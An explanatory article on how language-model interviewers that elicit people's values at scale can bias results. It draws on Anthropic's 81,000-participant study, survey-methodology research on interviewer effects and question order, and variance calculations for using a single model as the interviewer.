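# Risks and safeguards when language models interview people about their values at scale

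## What an interview about values by a language model consists of

An AI interviewer is a language model instructed to question a person, by text or voice, and to choose follow-up questions based on the answers. A value elicitation interview aims to find out what a person considers important and why, rather than to gather facts about them. Such interviews used to need a trained human for every conversation, which kept most studies small. Language models have removed that limit, and at least one AI company now tells participants that their answers will help shape its models.

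The largest study of this kind so far was run in December 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports that 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries were interviewed in 70 languages by Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. The model asked everyone the same set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. The largest earlier qualitative projects that Anthropic could find, including the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimonies, had about 60,000 participants.

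Anthropic's report describes the invitation as open to everyone with a Claude.ai account, but the terms at launch were narrower. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) limited the study to people on the Free, Pro and Max plans who had signed up at least two weeks earlier, and who might see a pop-up during the week it was open. The company said that it would analyse the answers, publish findings and use them to improve its models and services. On a privacy page, it added that it would store the interviews for up to five years. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says that the team turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. Anthropic wrote that the December interviews inform how it builds Claude and that they prompted further research, but its report names no particular change to Claude's training.

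### From the invitation to the use of the answers

Every interview of this kind involves an invitation, an interview guide, the turns the model writes, the person's answers, the coding and aggregation of those answers, and some use of the results in training or policy. Errors can occur at any of these stages.

The invitation determines who answers. A pop-up inside a product reaches people who already use it, and Anthropic acknowledges that its participants had found enough value in AI to keep using it. The opening message can also affect what participants share. The blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508* reproduces one participant's full transcript, in which the interviewer begins by asking people not to share private matters such as health details. Health came up anyway, and about a fifth of the people who hoped for "personal transformation" wanted support with mental health, but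 nobody can count the participants who withheld such details because of the request.

An interview guide lists the topics and core questions that the interviewer must cover. In an earlier test with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic's model drafted the guide and human researchers edited it. The drafting instructions included the researchers' hypotheses about each group, which could bias the questions towards the answers they expected. For the December study, the blog post and a second published transcript, *Interview with Claude* (2025), show the same sequence of questions. The interviewer asks what the person last used a chatbot for, then what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything. It then asks about an experience that felt like a step towards that vision, developments that would run against it, and anything the person wants to add. The questions about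 hopes come before those about fears, and Anthropic concedes that this order may have led people to dwell on the positive.

The model improvises between the core questions. Most of what it writes there leads up to a probe, a follow-up that asks for a reason, an example, more detail or a clarification. A confirmation probe states the interviewer's reading of an answer and asks whether it is right. In *Interview with Claude*, a visual-effects artist wanted an assistant to avoid worrying about forgetting things. The interviewer restated this as a wish to free up "mental bandwidth" for the work that mattered, and asked whether that sounded right. The artist agreed, although the phrase was the model's. If participants had switched on Claude's Memory feature, the interviewer could also draw on their past conversations, so a follow-up might have causes that do not appear in the transcript. Cotter,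 De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, observe that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in this study. Without them, a reader cannot distinguish what the researchers designed from what the model happened to do.

Answers also contain errors because people misread questions, get tired, or say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Anthropic suspects that some people put less effort into the later part of the interview, which included the question about concerns, and it filtered out those who skipped that question.

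Claude also coded the free-text answers, which means sorting them into categories so that they can be counted. It assigned each person's main wish to a single category but allowed any number of categories for concerns. The choice of rule changes the result. Unreliability was a concern for 27% of participants when Claude classified answers to the question about concerns, but for 37% when it searched whole interviews for any substantive mention of unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions. The category for a person's main wish could also depend on whether and how the model probed, because many people began with productivity and turned to family or free time only after the interviewer asked what lay behind the wish.

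Coding can also record things that participants were never asked about. For *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic used the same transcripts to study fear of job loss and had Claude infer participants' occupations and career stages from passing remarks. Claude could infer a career stage for only about half of the participants. Anthropic warns that such inferences may be wrong and recommends checking the findings with surveys that ask directly.

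Analysts combine the coded interviews to describe groups. About 23,000 participants lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half of the total, compared with about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Unless analysts weight the data, a global figure, such as the 67% of participants whom Claude rated as positive about AI, reflects larger groups more than smaller ones.

About 12% of participants worried that AI is too restricted, and 11% that it is too permissive or agreeable. A developer could cite either number to support changing its model, and even if both are accurate, the interviews don't show which should count for more.

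### Values, preferences and opinions

A value elicitation interview collects preferences and opinions as well as values. A value is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge what happens in them. A preference ranks one option above another in a particular setting. An opinion is a judgement on a particular matter, which the person may not care much about.

*anthropic research subject #80,508* is an interviewee's account of a single conversation that included a preference, an opinion and a value. The interviewee liked the planning mode of a coding tool (a preference), doubted that language models are the path to superintelligence (an opinion), and wanted to stay in control of the work and put care into it (a value). The distinction matters for training. A developer who records only the preference learns to keep the planning mode, but the value also implies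 that a model should leave room for the person's own judgement in tasks that never came up in the conversation.

Values are also harder to elicit because people seldom state them without prompting. The author first listed chores for AI to take over, and spoke of control and care only after several follow-up questions. Anthropic's nine categories of what people want mostly describe goals rather than values, such as "entrepreneurship" and "time freedom", and two people can share a goal for quite different reasons.

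### How people arrive at an answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps, following a model from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau. The respondent first works out what the question means (comprehension), then recalls relevant memories and beliefs (retrieval). They combine these into a view (judgement), often on the spot, because few people have already ranked what matters to them. Finally, they put the view into the form the question requires and decide how much of it to reveal (response).

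The magic-wand question shows how each step can go differently for different people. "AI" might mean a chatbot or any imaginable machine; one participant in Germany wanted it to clean windows and empty the dishwasher. At the retrieval step, people start from what is already on their minds, and the interviewer has just asked about their last use of a chatbot, which for many will have been a task at work. At the judgement step, they have to choose one wish from their whole life. The response step differs most from an ordinary questionnaire, because respondents talk instead of ticking a box, and a model assigns their answer to a category afterwards.

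Mistakes at these steps come in two kinds. Random error varies from one person to the next without a common direction, and so tends to cancel out in a large sample. Bias pushes many answers the same way. Suppose that researchers want the share of people who hold some value and interview a random sample of *n* people. The expected squared error of their estimate is

b² + p(1 − p)/n

where *p* is the share that the interviews record on average and *b* is the distance between that and the true share. With *p* at one half, the random part amounts to a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 interviews and 0.18 points for 80,000. If the interviewer's phrasing moves the recorded share by five points, the error from that source is five points in both studies. Steering, meaning any systematic shift in recorded values that the interviewer causes, whether or not anyone intended it, belongs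 to *b*. More interviews do nothing to reduce it, and they make the wrong figure look very precise.

### The same words or the same meaning

Survey researchers have long disagreed about how much an interviewer should be allowed to say. In standardised interviewing, every respondent hears the same words in the same order, and if a respondent is puzzled, the interviewer may only repeat the question or give a neutral prompt. Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione argued in *Standardized Survey Interviewing* (1990) that if everyone gets the same question, differences between answers should come from the respondents and not from the interviewers. Lucy Suchman and Brigitte Jordan objected in the same year that identical words can mean different things to different people, and that banning ordinary clarification leaves misunderstandings in the data. Conversational interviewing lets the interviewer explain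 what a question means.

In a 1997 experiment, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad compared standardized interviewing with a conversational style in which interviewers could explain the terms in a question. Respondents answered factual survey questions about fictional situations, so the correct answers were known. Both styles were almost perfectly accurate when the situation clearly fitted the question. When the fit was unclear, such as whether a floor lamp counts as household furniture, the conversational style raised accuracy by almost 60 percentage points, but the interviews took much longer.

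It is doubtful how far this result extends to values. An interviewer can pass on an official definition of furniture, but there is none for what a participant means by "control", and no correct answer to check the response against. An interviewer who helps a participant clarify a thought may instead supply it.

AI interviewers revive the dispute because they combine the two styles. The same model can repeat a core question tens of thousands of times and improvise everything around it. The published transcripts suggest that the model also improvises on the core questions. It asked both participants about unwelcome developments in identical words, but it varied the question about past experience. The visual-effects artist got a plain version, while the version in *anthropic research subject #80,508* has an extra clause about "true collaboration", which the model had assembled from earlier answers.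 Anthropic's report prints a third wording, "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" That invites a yes or a no, whereas in both transcripts the model asks the person to describe a time when it happened. The report's finding that 81% said yes may therefore rest partly on a question that assumed AI had taken the step. Two transcripts are too few to show how common this was among the 80,508 interviews.

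*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* tested the effect of improvised follow-up questions by randomly assigning respondents to one of three versions of a survey: no AI follow-ups, confirmation probes, or probes that asked for elaboration or relevance. Because the assignment was random, differences in the answers can be attributed to the probes.

Many qualitative researchers would reject both sides of the old dispute. Cotter and colleagues argue that human interviewers draw partly on their own lives to understand people, and that good ones reflect openly on how their background affects what they hear. In their view, a model working within set instructions can do neither, so it produces qualitative data without qualitative inquiry. A survey methodologist might worry that the model has too much freedom. Both objections can hold, because the model's follow-up questions can vary from person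 to person in ways that nobody planned and no interviewer can later explain.

### Other ways of asking the public

Most public-input exercises by AI developers have not used an AI interviewer. For Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI had more than 1,000 people rank alternative answers from its models and compared their choices with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of October 2026, reorganises the Model Spec around five underlying values, which makes it an obvious place to use findings about what people value. One exception is the moral graph, an OpenAI-funded project in which a chatbot interviewed people and drafted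 values cards, short texts that each state one value for the participant to approve.

For its Public Record, Anthropic (2026) also ran a conventional survey, using the polling company YouGov to put a fixed questionnaire to 51,993 Americans, including people who do not use AI. The results differ considerably from those of the interviews. Asked to pick their top three hopes from a list of 17, 48% of respondents included curing diseases, while only 9% of the interviewed Claude users gave any kind of societal transformation as their main wish. Job loss worried 64% of the Americans, who rated it on a list of possible harms, while 22% of the interviewed users raised jobs or the economy as a concern. The populations differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the method. But a list reminds people of things they would not have brought up, and asking what AI could do "for you" steers people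 away from answers such as cancer research. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) added dozens of in-person focus groups and an open call for questions from the public.

Anthropic's interviewer remains in use. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 2 December, covers about 2,000 Claude users and appears to be the follow-up the company announced with its December 2025 results. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that the study included 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again six months later, and that Claude scored the attitudes to AI that people expressed in interviews.

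The terms also changed for interviews after 23 March 2026. Anthropic may now combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may share responses with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the choices the participant makes during the session. Linking answers to use provides a way to check people's accounts of how they use AI, which may not match what they do. In the test with professionals, 65% described AI's main role in their work as collaborating with them rather than doing the task for them, but only 47% of the tasks in Anthropic's separate data on Claude use looked collaborative. The link could also make some participants more guarded with the interviewer.

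## One model in place of many interviewers

A survey organisation that needs 1,000 interviews usually hires dozens of people to conduct them. Each interviewer influences the answers in a slightly different way, and across a large team these differences partly cancel out. Anthropic's December 2025 study had 80,508 participants and, in effect, one interviewer, a language model. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the model interviews and how much its habits affect the answers when there are no other interviewers to offset them.

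### How interviewers affect answers

An interviewer effect is any influence that an interviewer's identity or behavior has on answers. Race is the best-documented example. *Virtual Interviewers, Social Identities, and Survey Measurement Error* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2020) lists eleven studies that looked for such effects. The studies included 145 questions about race or ethnicity, and the answers to 85 of them varied with the interviewer's race or ethnicity. The proportion ranged from about a third of the questions in one study to all of them in two others. These counts don't measure how large the differences were.

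The usual explanation is politeness. According to Pew Research Center, most respondents want to avoid offending the "polite stranger" who has called them, so they hold back any mistrust of the group the stranger seems to belong to. In Pew's 2016 telephone survey, some answers depended on the race or ethnicity that respondents inferred from the interviewer's voice. Gender has similar effects, and both characteristics matter most when the question is about them. An AI interviewer that asks people what they think of AI is in a comparable position, because its most obvious characteristic is also the subject of the interview.

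Interviewers' opinions can also affect the results. In 1929 the sociologist Stuart Rice described interviews with destitute men in New York. An interviewer who supported prohibition tended to record drink as the cause of the men's poverty, while a socialist tended to record industrial conditions. The interviewers' records of the men's own explanations differed in the same way. Rice could not tell whether the interviewers had influenced the men's answers or had heard what they expected to hear.

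An interviewer's skill matters most when they have to improvise. Thomas Mangione, Floyd Fowler and Thomas Louis reported in 1992 that interviewers differed most on the questions that needed the most probing, and an interview about values consists largely of such questions. But more freedom does not always make interviewers less consistent. In a national face-to-face survey, Brady West and colleagues (2018) found that letting interviewers explain questions improved the answers without making interviewers differ much more from one another.

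Interviewers' effects on answers need to be measured with some care, because interviewers often work near where they live. One who records many religious answers may have an unusual manner, or may work in a religious town. In the 1940s the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis addressed this problem by giving investigators random parts of the same sample. Their results should then differ only by chance, unless the investigators themselves affect the answers. Suppose 50 interviewers each question 20 people, and half the population would say yes to some question. Chance alone would give the interviewers' percentages a standard deviation of about 11 points. Any spread beyond that is evidence of interviewer variance, the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers.

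Conrad and colleagues used a similar design with animated interviewers. They combined two face models, two voices, two races and two genders to make 16 virtual interviewers, and assigned each to about 108 of their 1,735 respondents. Half the respondents were Black and half white. The questions covered racial quotas, the roles of men and women, and private matters such as body weight. Afterwards, respondents rated the animations near the middle of a scale from "totally nonhuman" to "totally human".

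Respondents also chose a virtual interviewer for an imaginary future session. Conrad and colleagues found that 79% of Black respondents picked a Black interviewer and 52% of white respondents picked a white one. White respondents who chose a white interviewer also tended to rate white people more warmly than Black people, and Black respondents who chose a Black interviewer showed the opposite pattern. Respondents made these choices after answering, so the association does not show that the interviewer's face had changed their answers. But it suggests a problem with letting participants pick their interviewer, since people with different attitudes would end up with different interviewers.

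In an experiment with simulated job interviews, the appearance of the AI interviewer's avatar also influenced how fair applicants thought the process was (Technical University of Munich, *How Avatar Appearances Shape Perceptions of AI Hiring*, 2026).

A text chat has no face or accent, but a spoken interview needs a voice, and listeners will infer an age, a gender and a background from it. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out that software can select a different voice for each call. They suspect that this would have effects like those of varying the human interviewer, though they knew of no experiment that had tried it. Most of them work for a company that builds such systems. Using one voice throughout a study avoids differences between voices, but exposes every participant to whatever effect that voice has.

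### AI interviewers against people and fixed questions

Few studies have randomly assigned people to a human or an AI interviewer, and those have been small. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared six interviews by students with five by GPT-4 Turbo, all using the same questions about politics. Two assistants checked every interviewer turn against the guidelines and counted an average of 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human interview, but the AI interviews also lasted longer, 22 minutes against 16.

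The students and the model made different mistakes. Students accounted for 94% of the failures to restate an answer as instructed and 75% of the cases where an interviewer suggested an answer. The model accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear reply. In a value elicitation interview, suggesting an answer could lead participants to say something they don't mean, and failing to follow up could leave a vague wish as the final answer.

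*Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 41 university students chatted by text with either a trained but non-expert human or a small open-weight model. Students gave somewhat longer answers to the human interviewers, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Only students with the AI interviewer skipped questions. A pilot described in *AInterviewer* (2026) also compared human and AI interviewers. Relevance scores averaged 4.9 in both groups, while specificity scores averaged 3.8 with humans and 3.5 with the AI, a difference that was not significant.

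These results do not prove that the two kinds of interviewer are equally good. A study with 20 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. It would usually miss a difference of ordinary size, even one that matters in practice.

Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, asked sociologists to judge the quality of the interviewing. In the first test, doctoral students graded 20 text interviews by a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, on a scale where 3 stood for an average human expert working by text chat. The mean grade was 2.95, and no interview received a 5. The second test compared interviews by AI models with interviews by four people who had, or were about to have, a doctorate. Eight other doctoral students graded the transcripts without knowing whether a person or an AI had conducted each interview.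 They gave each transcript one grade relative to what a top expert could have achieved by text chat, and another relative to what a top expert could have achieved face to face.

| Type of interview | Mean grade, text-chat standard | Mean grade, face-to-face standard |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

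Each mean is based on 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the AI's lead over humans in text chat could easily be due to chance, as could the gap between the AI's voice interviews and the face-to-face ones. There were only four human interviewers, so the result also depends heavily on who they were. The test does show that specialists who read the transcripts did not find the AI interviews plainly inferior. They graded how skilfully each interview was conducted and could not check whether the answers were true.

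An AI interviewer can also replace a form, and studies of this use have larger samples. Geiecke and Jaravel recruited 466 Americans and randomly assigned them to discuss what makes life meaningful with GPT-4o or to write about it in text boxes. Those interviewed wrote 460 words on average, while those using text boxes wrote 190. Two sociologists compared 20 pairs of texts and found the interview more informative in 75% of their judgements. But the researchers had paired the texts by their rank in length within each group, so the interview was generally longer. Participants saw less of a difference. When they rated how well the text captured their views on a four-point scale, the interviews scored 3.58 and the text boxes 3.45.

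A more demanding comparison gives everybody follow-up questions and varies only their source. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison among 399 employees of a large technology company, on what people value in AI systems, such as safety or fairness. One group always got the same two follow-ups, a request to elaborate and a request for an example. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the follow-ups for two other groups. For one of these, it also summarised the conversation at the end and asked whether the summary was right.

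People were more satisfied when the model improvised the follow-up questions, with average scores of 6.7 and 7.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.2 for fixed follow-ups. Yet all three groups wrote about 250 words, and when the researchers coded a sample of 39 conversations, they found no significant difference in the substance of the answers. Only 32% of the coded passages gave the reason behind a belief, and 22% contained a concrete example. The model often asked about AI or people in general, for instance how AI systems could better promote human autonomy, when a question about the participant's own life might have revealed more. Newer models may probe better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the result is a reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence of depth.

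### Who finishes the interview

Most of these comparisons describe people who completed the interview, and completion rates vary widely between studies. Chopra and Haaland (2023), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, had GPT-4 interview 395 Americans about why they owned no shares. More than 95% answered every question, the median interview lasted 27 minutes, and answers did not get shorter as the interviews went on. For future interviews, 53% preferred an AI interviewer and 21% preferred a human.

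However, the researchers had screened out people who were inattentive or unwilling to answer open questions, and had told the rest beforehand that an AI would interview them. Nobody in the study talked to a human interviewer, so participants were comparing the AI interview they had just had with a human interview they imagined.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for completion. The researchers assigned 1,039 members of German online panels to a voice interview about migration, a text interview, or a choice between the two. The text interviewer was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the voice interviewer was OpenAI's GPT Realtime model of August 2025. Only 571 people, or 55%, remained in the analysis. The researchers lost about a quarter of the original group because participants had to type an identification number by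 hand, and some interviews could not be matched to the survey. Others gave up, most often those assigned to voice. Of the people given a choice, 72% picked text.

Participants spoke about 609 words on average in the voice interviews and typed about 300 in the text interviews, where their messages became noticeably shorter after about ten exchanges. Speaking was harder to set up, with 56% of voice participants reporting no problems giving answers, compared with 79% in text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of speech, because the voice interviews also used a different model with a slightly different prompt.

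Participants who finished gave the interviewer ratings above the midpoint of the scale for politeness, clarity and impartiality. Most said the conversation captured their views better than the questionnaire that followed, and fewer than 1% reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour. Even so, many would prefer a questionnaire next time, especially those who had typed their answers. The ratings leave out people who quit, whose opinion was probably lower.

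Getting people to finish an interview is even harder by telephone. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, called 104 members of a US survey panel who had agreed to take surveys by phone. In the April 2025 round, 70 picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction, and 30 completed the survey. Lang and Eskenazi (2025), in *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI*, describe a system that made 2,539 direct calls in Peru, mostly to university students, and obtained 131 complete interviews, or 5%. When they compared the transcripts with what experienced human interviewers usually collect, they judged the AI adequate on structured questions but weaker at probing. Companies that develop or use these systems took part in both studies. Neither study randomly assigned people to a human caller, so the low completion rates may be due as much to telephone surveys in general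 as to AI.

### The case for one interviewer

The evidence so far supports a fairly strong case for the method. The realistic alternative to 80,000 AI interviews is usually a questionnaire, or a few dozen conversations that cannot represent a country, rather than 80,000 interviews by experts. Chopra and Haaland estimate that their approach cuts the cost and time of interviewing by at least a factor of ten, and they collected all their interviews in two weeks.

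Large numbers of open conversations also reveal things that a questionnaire would miss. In the study of meaning in life, participants named pets as a major source of meaning as often as religion (17% each), and a researcher writing a list of options might well have left pets out. In Germany, supporters of the Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats gave fairly similar answers on a scale from easier to more restricted immigration. Wuttke and colleagues found that, in conversation, social cohesion made up 19% of what Social Democrat supporters raised but only 9% of what Free Democrat supporters raised. A developer or government that saw only the scale would conclude that the two groups wanted nearly the same thing.

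Probing can also change the apparent reason for a decision. Many of Chopra and Haaland's participants first said that they had too little money to buy shares, although the researchers had selected people who were able to save. Further questions often revealed that they were afraid of losing what they had. According to Geiecke and Jaravel, a later version of that study found that what people said in the interviews predicted their choices in a survey eight months later. Interviews that recorded only passing remarks, or the model's own suggestions, would be unlikely to predict those choices.

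Using a single model as the interviewer also has advantages. Software records every word the model writes, so researchers can inspect its behaviour, which is rarely possible with a large field team. They can also test it in advance. Before their German study, Wuttke and colleagues had assistants pose as difficult respondents who gave nonsensical answers or tried to sabotage the conversation, then revised the prompt in response. If researchers find a fault, they can correct it once for all later interviews, whereas a survey organisation would have to retrain its staff and hope that they all complied.

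Using one interviewer can also make comparisons between groups fairer. Suppose the model's manner raises the share of people who mention privacy by four percentage points in every group. Each group's share is then too high, but the difference between young and old people is still right because the error cancels out. When human interviewers each work in their own region, a difference between regions may partly be a difference between interviewers.

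This argument fails if the model affects groups differently, which could easily happen through speech recognition. Tirumala and colleagues cite average error rates of about 11% of words for live transcription, and note that strong accents can make recognition worse. A voice interviewer that misunderstands some groups more often will ask them worse follow-up questions, and the resulting error will not cancel when the groups are compared. The argument also applies only to comparisons. Estimating what share of people hold a value still requires knowing how far the interviewer has shifted the answers.

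### How much one interviewer's habits could matter

Survey statistics offers a way to estimate how large that shift could be. Let an answer be 1 if a person mentions some value and 0 if not, and write the answer that person *i* gives to interviewer *j* as

y_ij = μ + b_j + e_ij

Here μ is the average that the whole pool of possible interviewers would obtain, b_j is the usual deviation of interviewer *j* from that average, and e_ij covers everything particular to the person and the conversation. The total variance of the answers is σ², and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people with the same interviewer. If researchers assign people to interviewers at random, ρ is also the share of the variance that comes from interviewers, so b_j has variance ρσ² and e_ij has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

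Now suppose that *k* interviewers conduct *m* interviews each, which makes *n* = *km* interviews in total. Averaging over *k* interviewers divides their part of the variance by *k*, and averaging over *n* people divides the rest by *n*. The variance of the overall mean is

ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Since *k* equals *n*/*m*, this is the same as

(σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the factor by which interviewers inflate the variance. If 50 interviewers each conduct 20 of the 1,000 interviews and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38. The standard error of a 50% share rises from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The study is then about as precise as one with 725 people and no interviewer effects, which is a tolerable loss.

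With a single interviewer, *m* equals *n*. For 80,000 interviews and a share of 50%, σ² is 0.25 and the ordinary sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points. The interviewer's typical deviation is √(ρσ²) = √(0.02 × 0.25), or about 7 points. The 80,000 interviews therefore estimate the average of the pool no more precisely than 50 interviews conducted by 50 different interviewers.

No standard error calculated from the study's own data will include those 7 points, because it is based on how much the answers differ from one another, and the interviewer's deviation is part of every answer. When a study uses 50 interviewers, researchers can compare their averages to see how much they vary. They can't do this with a single interviewer, whose deviation biases the results instead of adding random variation as it would in a large team.

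The ρ of 0.02 is borrowed from human interviewers and is only illustrative. The value for AI models could be quite different and would vary between questions. The typical deviation would be 3.5 points if ρ were 0.005 and 11 points if it were 0.05. It is also debatable whether the pool should contain every current model, every version of one company's model, or every reasonable set of instructions for a single version. The average of any such pool may also be wrong, so the 7 points measure how far one interviewer might differ from other interviewers, not how far it is from the truth.

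A model's wording varies between conversations. The text interviewer in the German study ran at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that makes the choice of words partly random. Random differences between conversations are part of e_ij and average out over many interviews, but a lasting tendency, such as asking more follow-up questions about hopes than about fears, is part of b_j and does not average out.

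The telephone survey by Leybzon and colleagues contains a small example of such a tendency. In the March 2025 round, some respondents described themselves as "liberal" when the options were "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal". The system recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant. Fifty human interviewers would probably have resolved the ambiguity in several ways, and some would have asked. A single system that always chooses the milder option makes the sample look more moderate than it is, however many people take part. The researchers noticed the problem when they reviewed the calls, and changed the system to ask.

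### A new version is a new interviewer

AI companies replace their models often, and a study that switches to a new version changes its interviewer. Just before Wuttke and colleagues began their fieldwork in Germany, OpenAI released GPT-5. They tried it in place of GPT-4o, the model they had developed and tested their prompts on, and the interviews became markedly worse. GPT-5 did not keep the conversation on topic and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long. The team went back to GPT-4o for the main study.

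GPT-5 was the newer model, and better prompts might have made it the better interviewer, so the pre-test provides little evidence about which model interviews best in general. It does show that the interviewer consists of a model together with its instructions and settings, and that a prompt that works well with one version may not work with the next. Changing only the instructions can also affect how well a model interviews. In the 2024 study with students, GPT-4 Turbo asked suitable follow-up questions in internal tests but often failed to do so in the real interviews. Wuttke and colleagues took this as a sign that small changes to a prompt can have unintended side effects.

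An obviously bad interviewer is at least easy to notice. A new version that conducts perfectly good interviews but shifts the answers a little is a greater danger to studies that follow opinion over time. Suppose that an old version of a model conducts the interviews in one year and a new version does so in the next. The change that the study records is

(true change in the population) + (b_new − b_old)

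If the two versions were as different as two interviewers drawn at random, with ρ = 0.02 as before, the second part would typically be 10 percentage points for a share near 50%. Successive models from one company are probably more alike, but even if the correlation between their deviations were 0.9, the typical difference would be about 3 points. With 80,000 interviews in each year, the standard error of the change would be 0.25 points, so an analyst could easily mistake the effect of a model update for a change in public values.

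For its research on wellbeing, Anthropic interviewed some of the same people again after six months. Interviewing the same people twice removes differences between samples, but comparing their answers also requires using the same model and instructions in both rounds, or estimating how much a change in either would affect the results. Researchers can get that estimate by running the old and new versions side by side for a while and randomly assigning people to one or the other. They need to plan this overlap before the provider withdraws the old version.

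An update can also change who finishes the interview. Between their two rounds of calls, Leybzon and colleagues made their system's voice smoother, reduced its delays, and had it speak up when a silence went on too long. Among people who got past the introduction, completion rose from 32% to 73%. Part of the increase came from giving some people a shorter questionnaire in the second round, but 57% finished even with the long one. If impatient people or those with hearing difficulties gave up more often in the first round, the two rounds would produce different results even if nobody had changed their mind.

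### Fixed versions and several models

The simplest protection is to use one version of the model for the whole study. Several research teams used dated versions of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI keeps unchanged for as long as it offers them. If researchers name the version, readers know which interviewer produced the results, and others can repeat the study while that version still exists. Lang and Eskenazi kept the models behind their telephone system confidential, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a later survey uses the same interviewer.

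A provider can retire even a dated version of its model. The 41-student experiment avoided this problem by running a 7-billion-parameter model on local hardware. Rogers and Carlsen cite reproducibility and data protection as advantages of this arrangement. However, a locally run model may be a less capable interviewer. Wuttke and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that closed models still performed better, although they considered open ones acceptable for text interviews.

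Keeping the version fixed also keeps its tendencies fixed, which helps a study of trends but does not make the level of any single estimate more accurate. To improve that accuracy, researchers could imitate a traditional field team by dividing participants at random among several models. If five models were independent draws from the pool, the average of their results would typically deviate by about 3 points, compared with 7 for a single model. The differences between their results would also provide a first estimate of ρ for AI interviewers. The assignment must be random within each country and language, or differences between models would again be mixed up with differences between people.

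*InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes a design close to this. Five AI interviewers each conducted a study on each of three topics, using the same interview guides, with 450 people across the 15 studies. The researchers also had all five interview the same 30 simulated participants on each topic. Using the same respondents makes it easier to see how the interviewers differ, provided that simulated people respond to an interviewer's habits as real people do. With 30 people per study, the human interviews can reveal only large differences in what people say.

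Using several models helps less if they share the same habits, and there are good reasons to expect that they do. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and reward them for answers that people approve of. Researchers would also give them the same interview guide. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Those questions had correct answers, and the way models interview people may not be correlated to the same degree. But the finding makes it hard to treat five leading models as five independent interviewers.

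The effect of shared habits is easy to add to the formula. Measure each model against a wider pool that includes human interviewers, and let *c* be the share of the variance in the models' deviations that is common to all of them. With *k* models, the interviewer part of the variance is

ρσ²[c + (1 − c)/k]

If *c* is one half and ρ is again 0.02, using five models reduces the typical deviation only from 7 points to about 5.5, and no number of models can bring it below 5. Comparing the models reveals only the part of the deviation that they do not share. Close agreement could mean that none of them has much influence on the answers, or that they all shift them in the same direction.

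Adding models also has practical drawbacks. The pre-test with GPT-5 suggests that researchers would have to adapt and test the prompt for each model, and including a poor interviewer for the sake of variety would lower the quality of the data. Assigning a random part of the sample to trained human interviewers may be more informative, because they are less likely to share the models' habits. The study would need enough of them that the result did not depend on a few individuals, as it may have with the four in Geiecke and Jaravel's test. A gap between the human and AI results would show that at least one group of interviewers was shifting the answers, but finding out which would take further work.

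## Question order and wording

The order and wording of questions affect the answers in any interview. Survey researchers have measured these effects since the 1940s, mostly with fixed questionnaires. The effects are harder to measure when an AI conducts the interview, because it writes many of its questions during the conversation.

### How an earlier question changes a later answer

A question-order effect occurs when earlier questions change how people answer a later one. In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send news home, and 37% said yes. Among respondents who were first asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% were willing to admit communist ones. People who had just claimed this right for American reporters apparently found it awkward to deny it to communist reporters.

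*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes this experiment and reports new versions of two others, run in 12 countries with 25,640 respondents. In the original version of one of those two, from 1947, researchers asked Americans whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money to influence elections. Approval of union spending was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it followed the question about businesses. Approval of business spending was 14% when that question came first and 24% when it came second.

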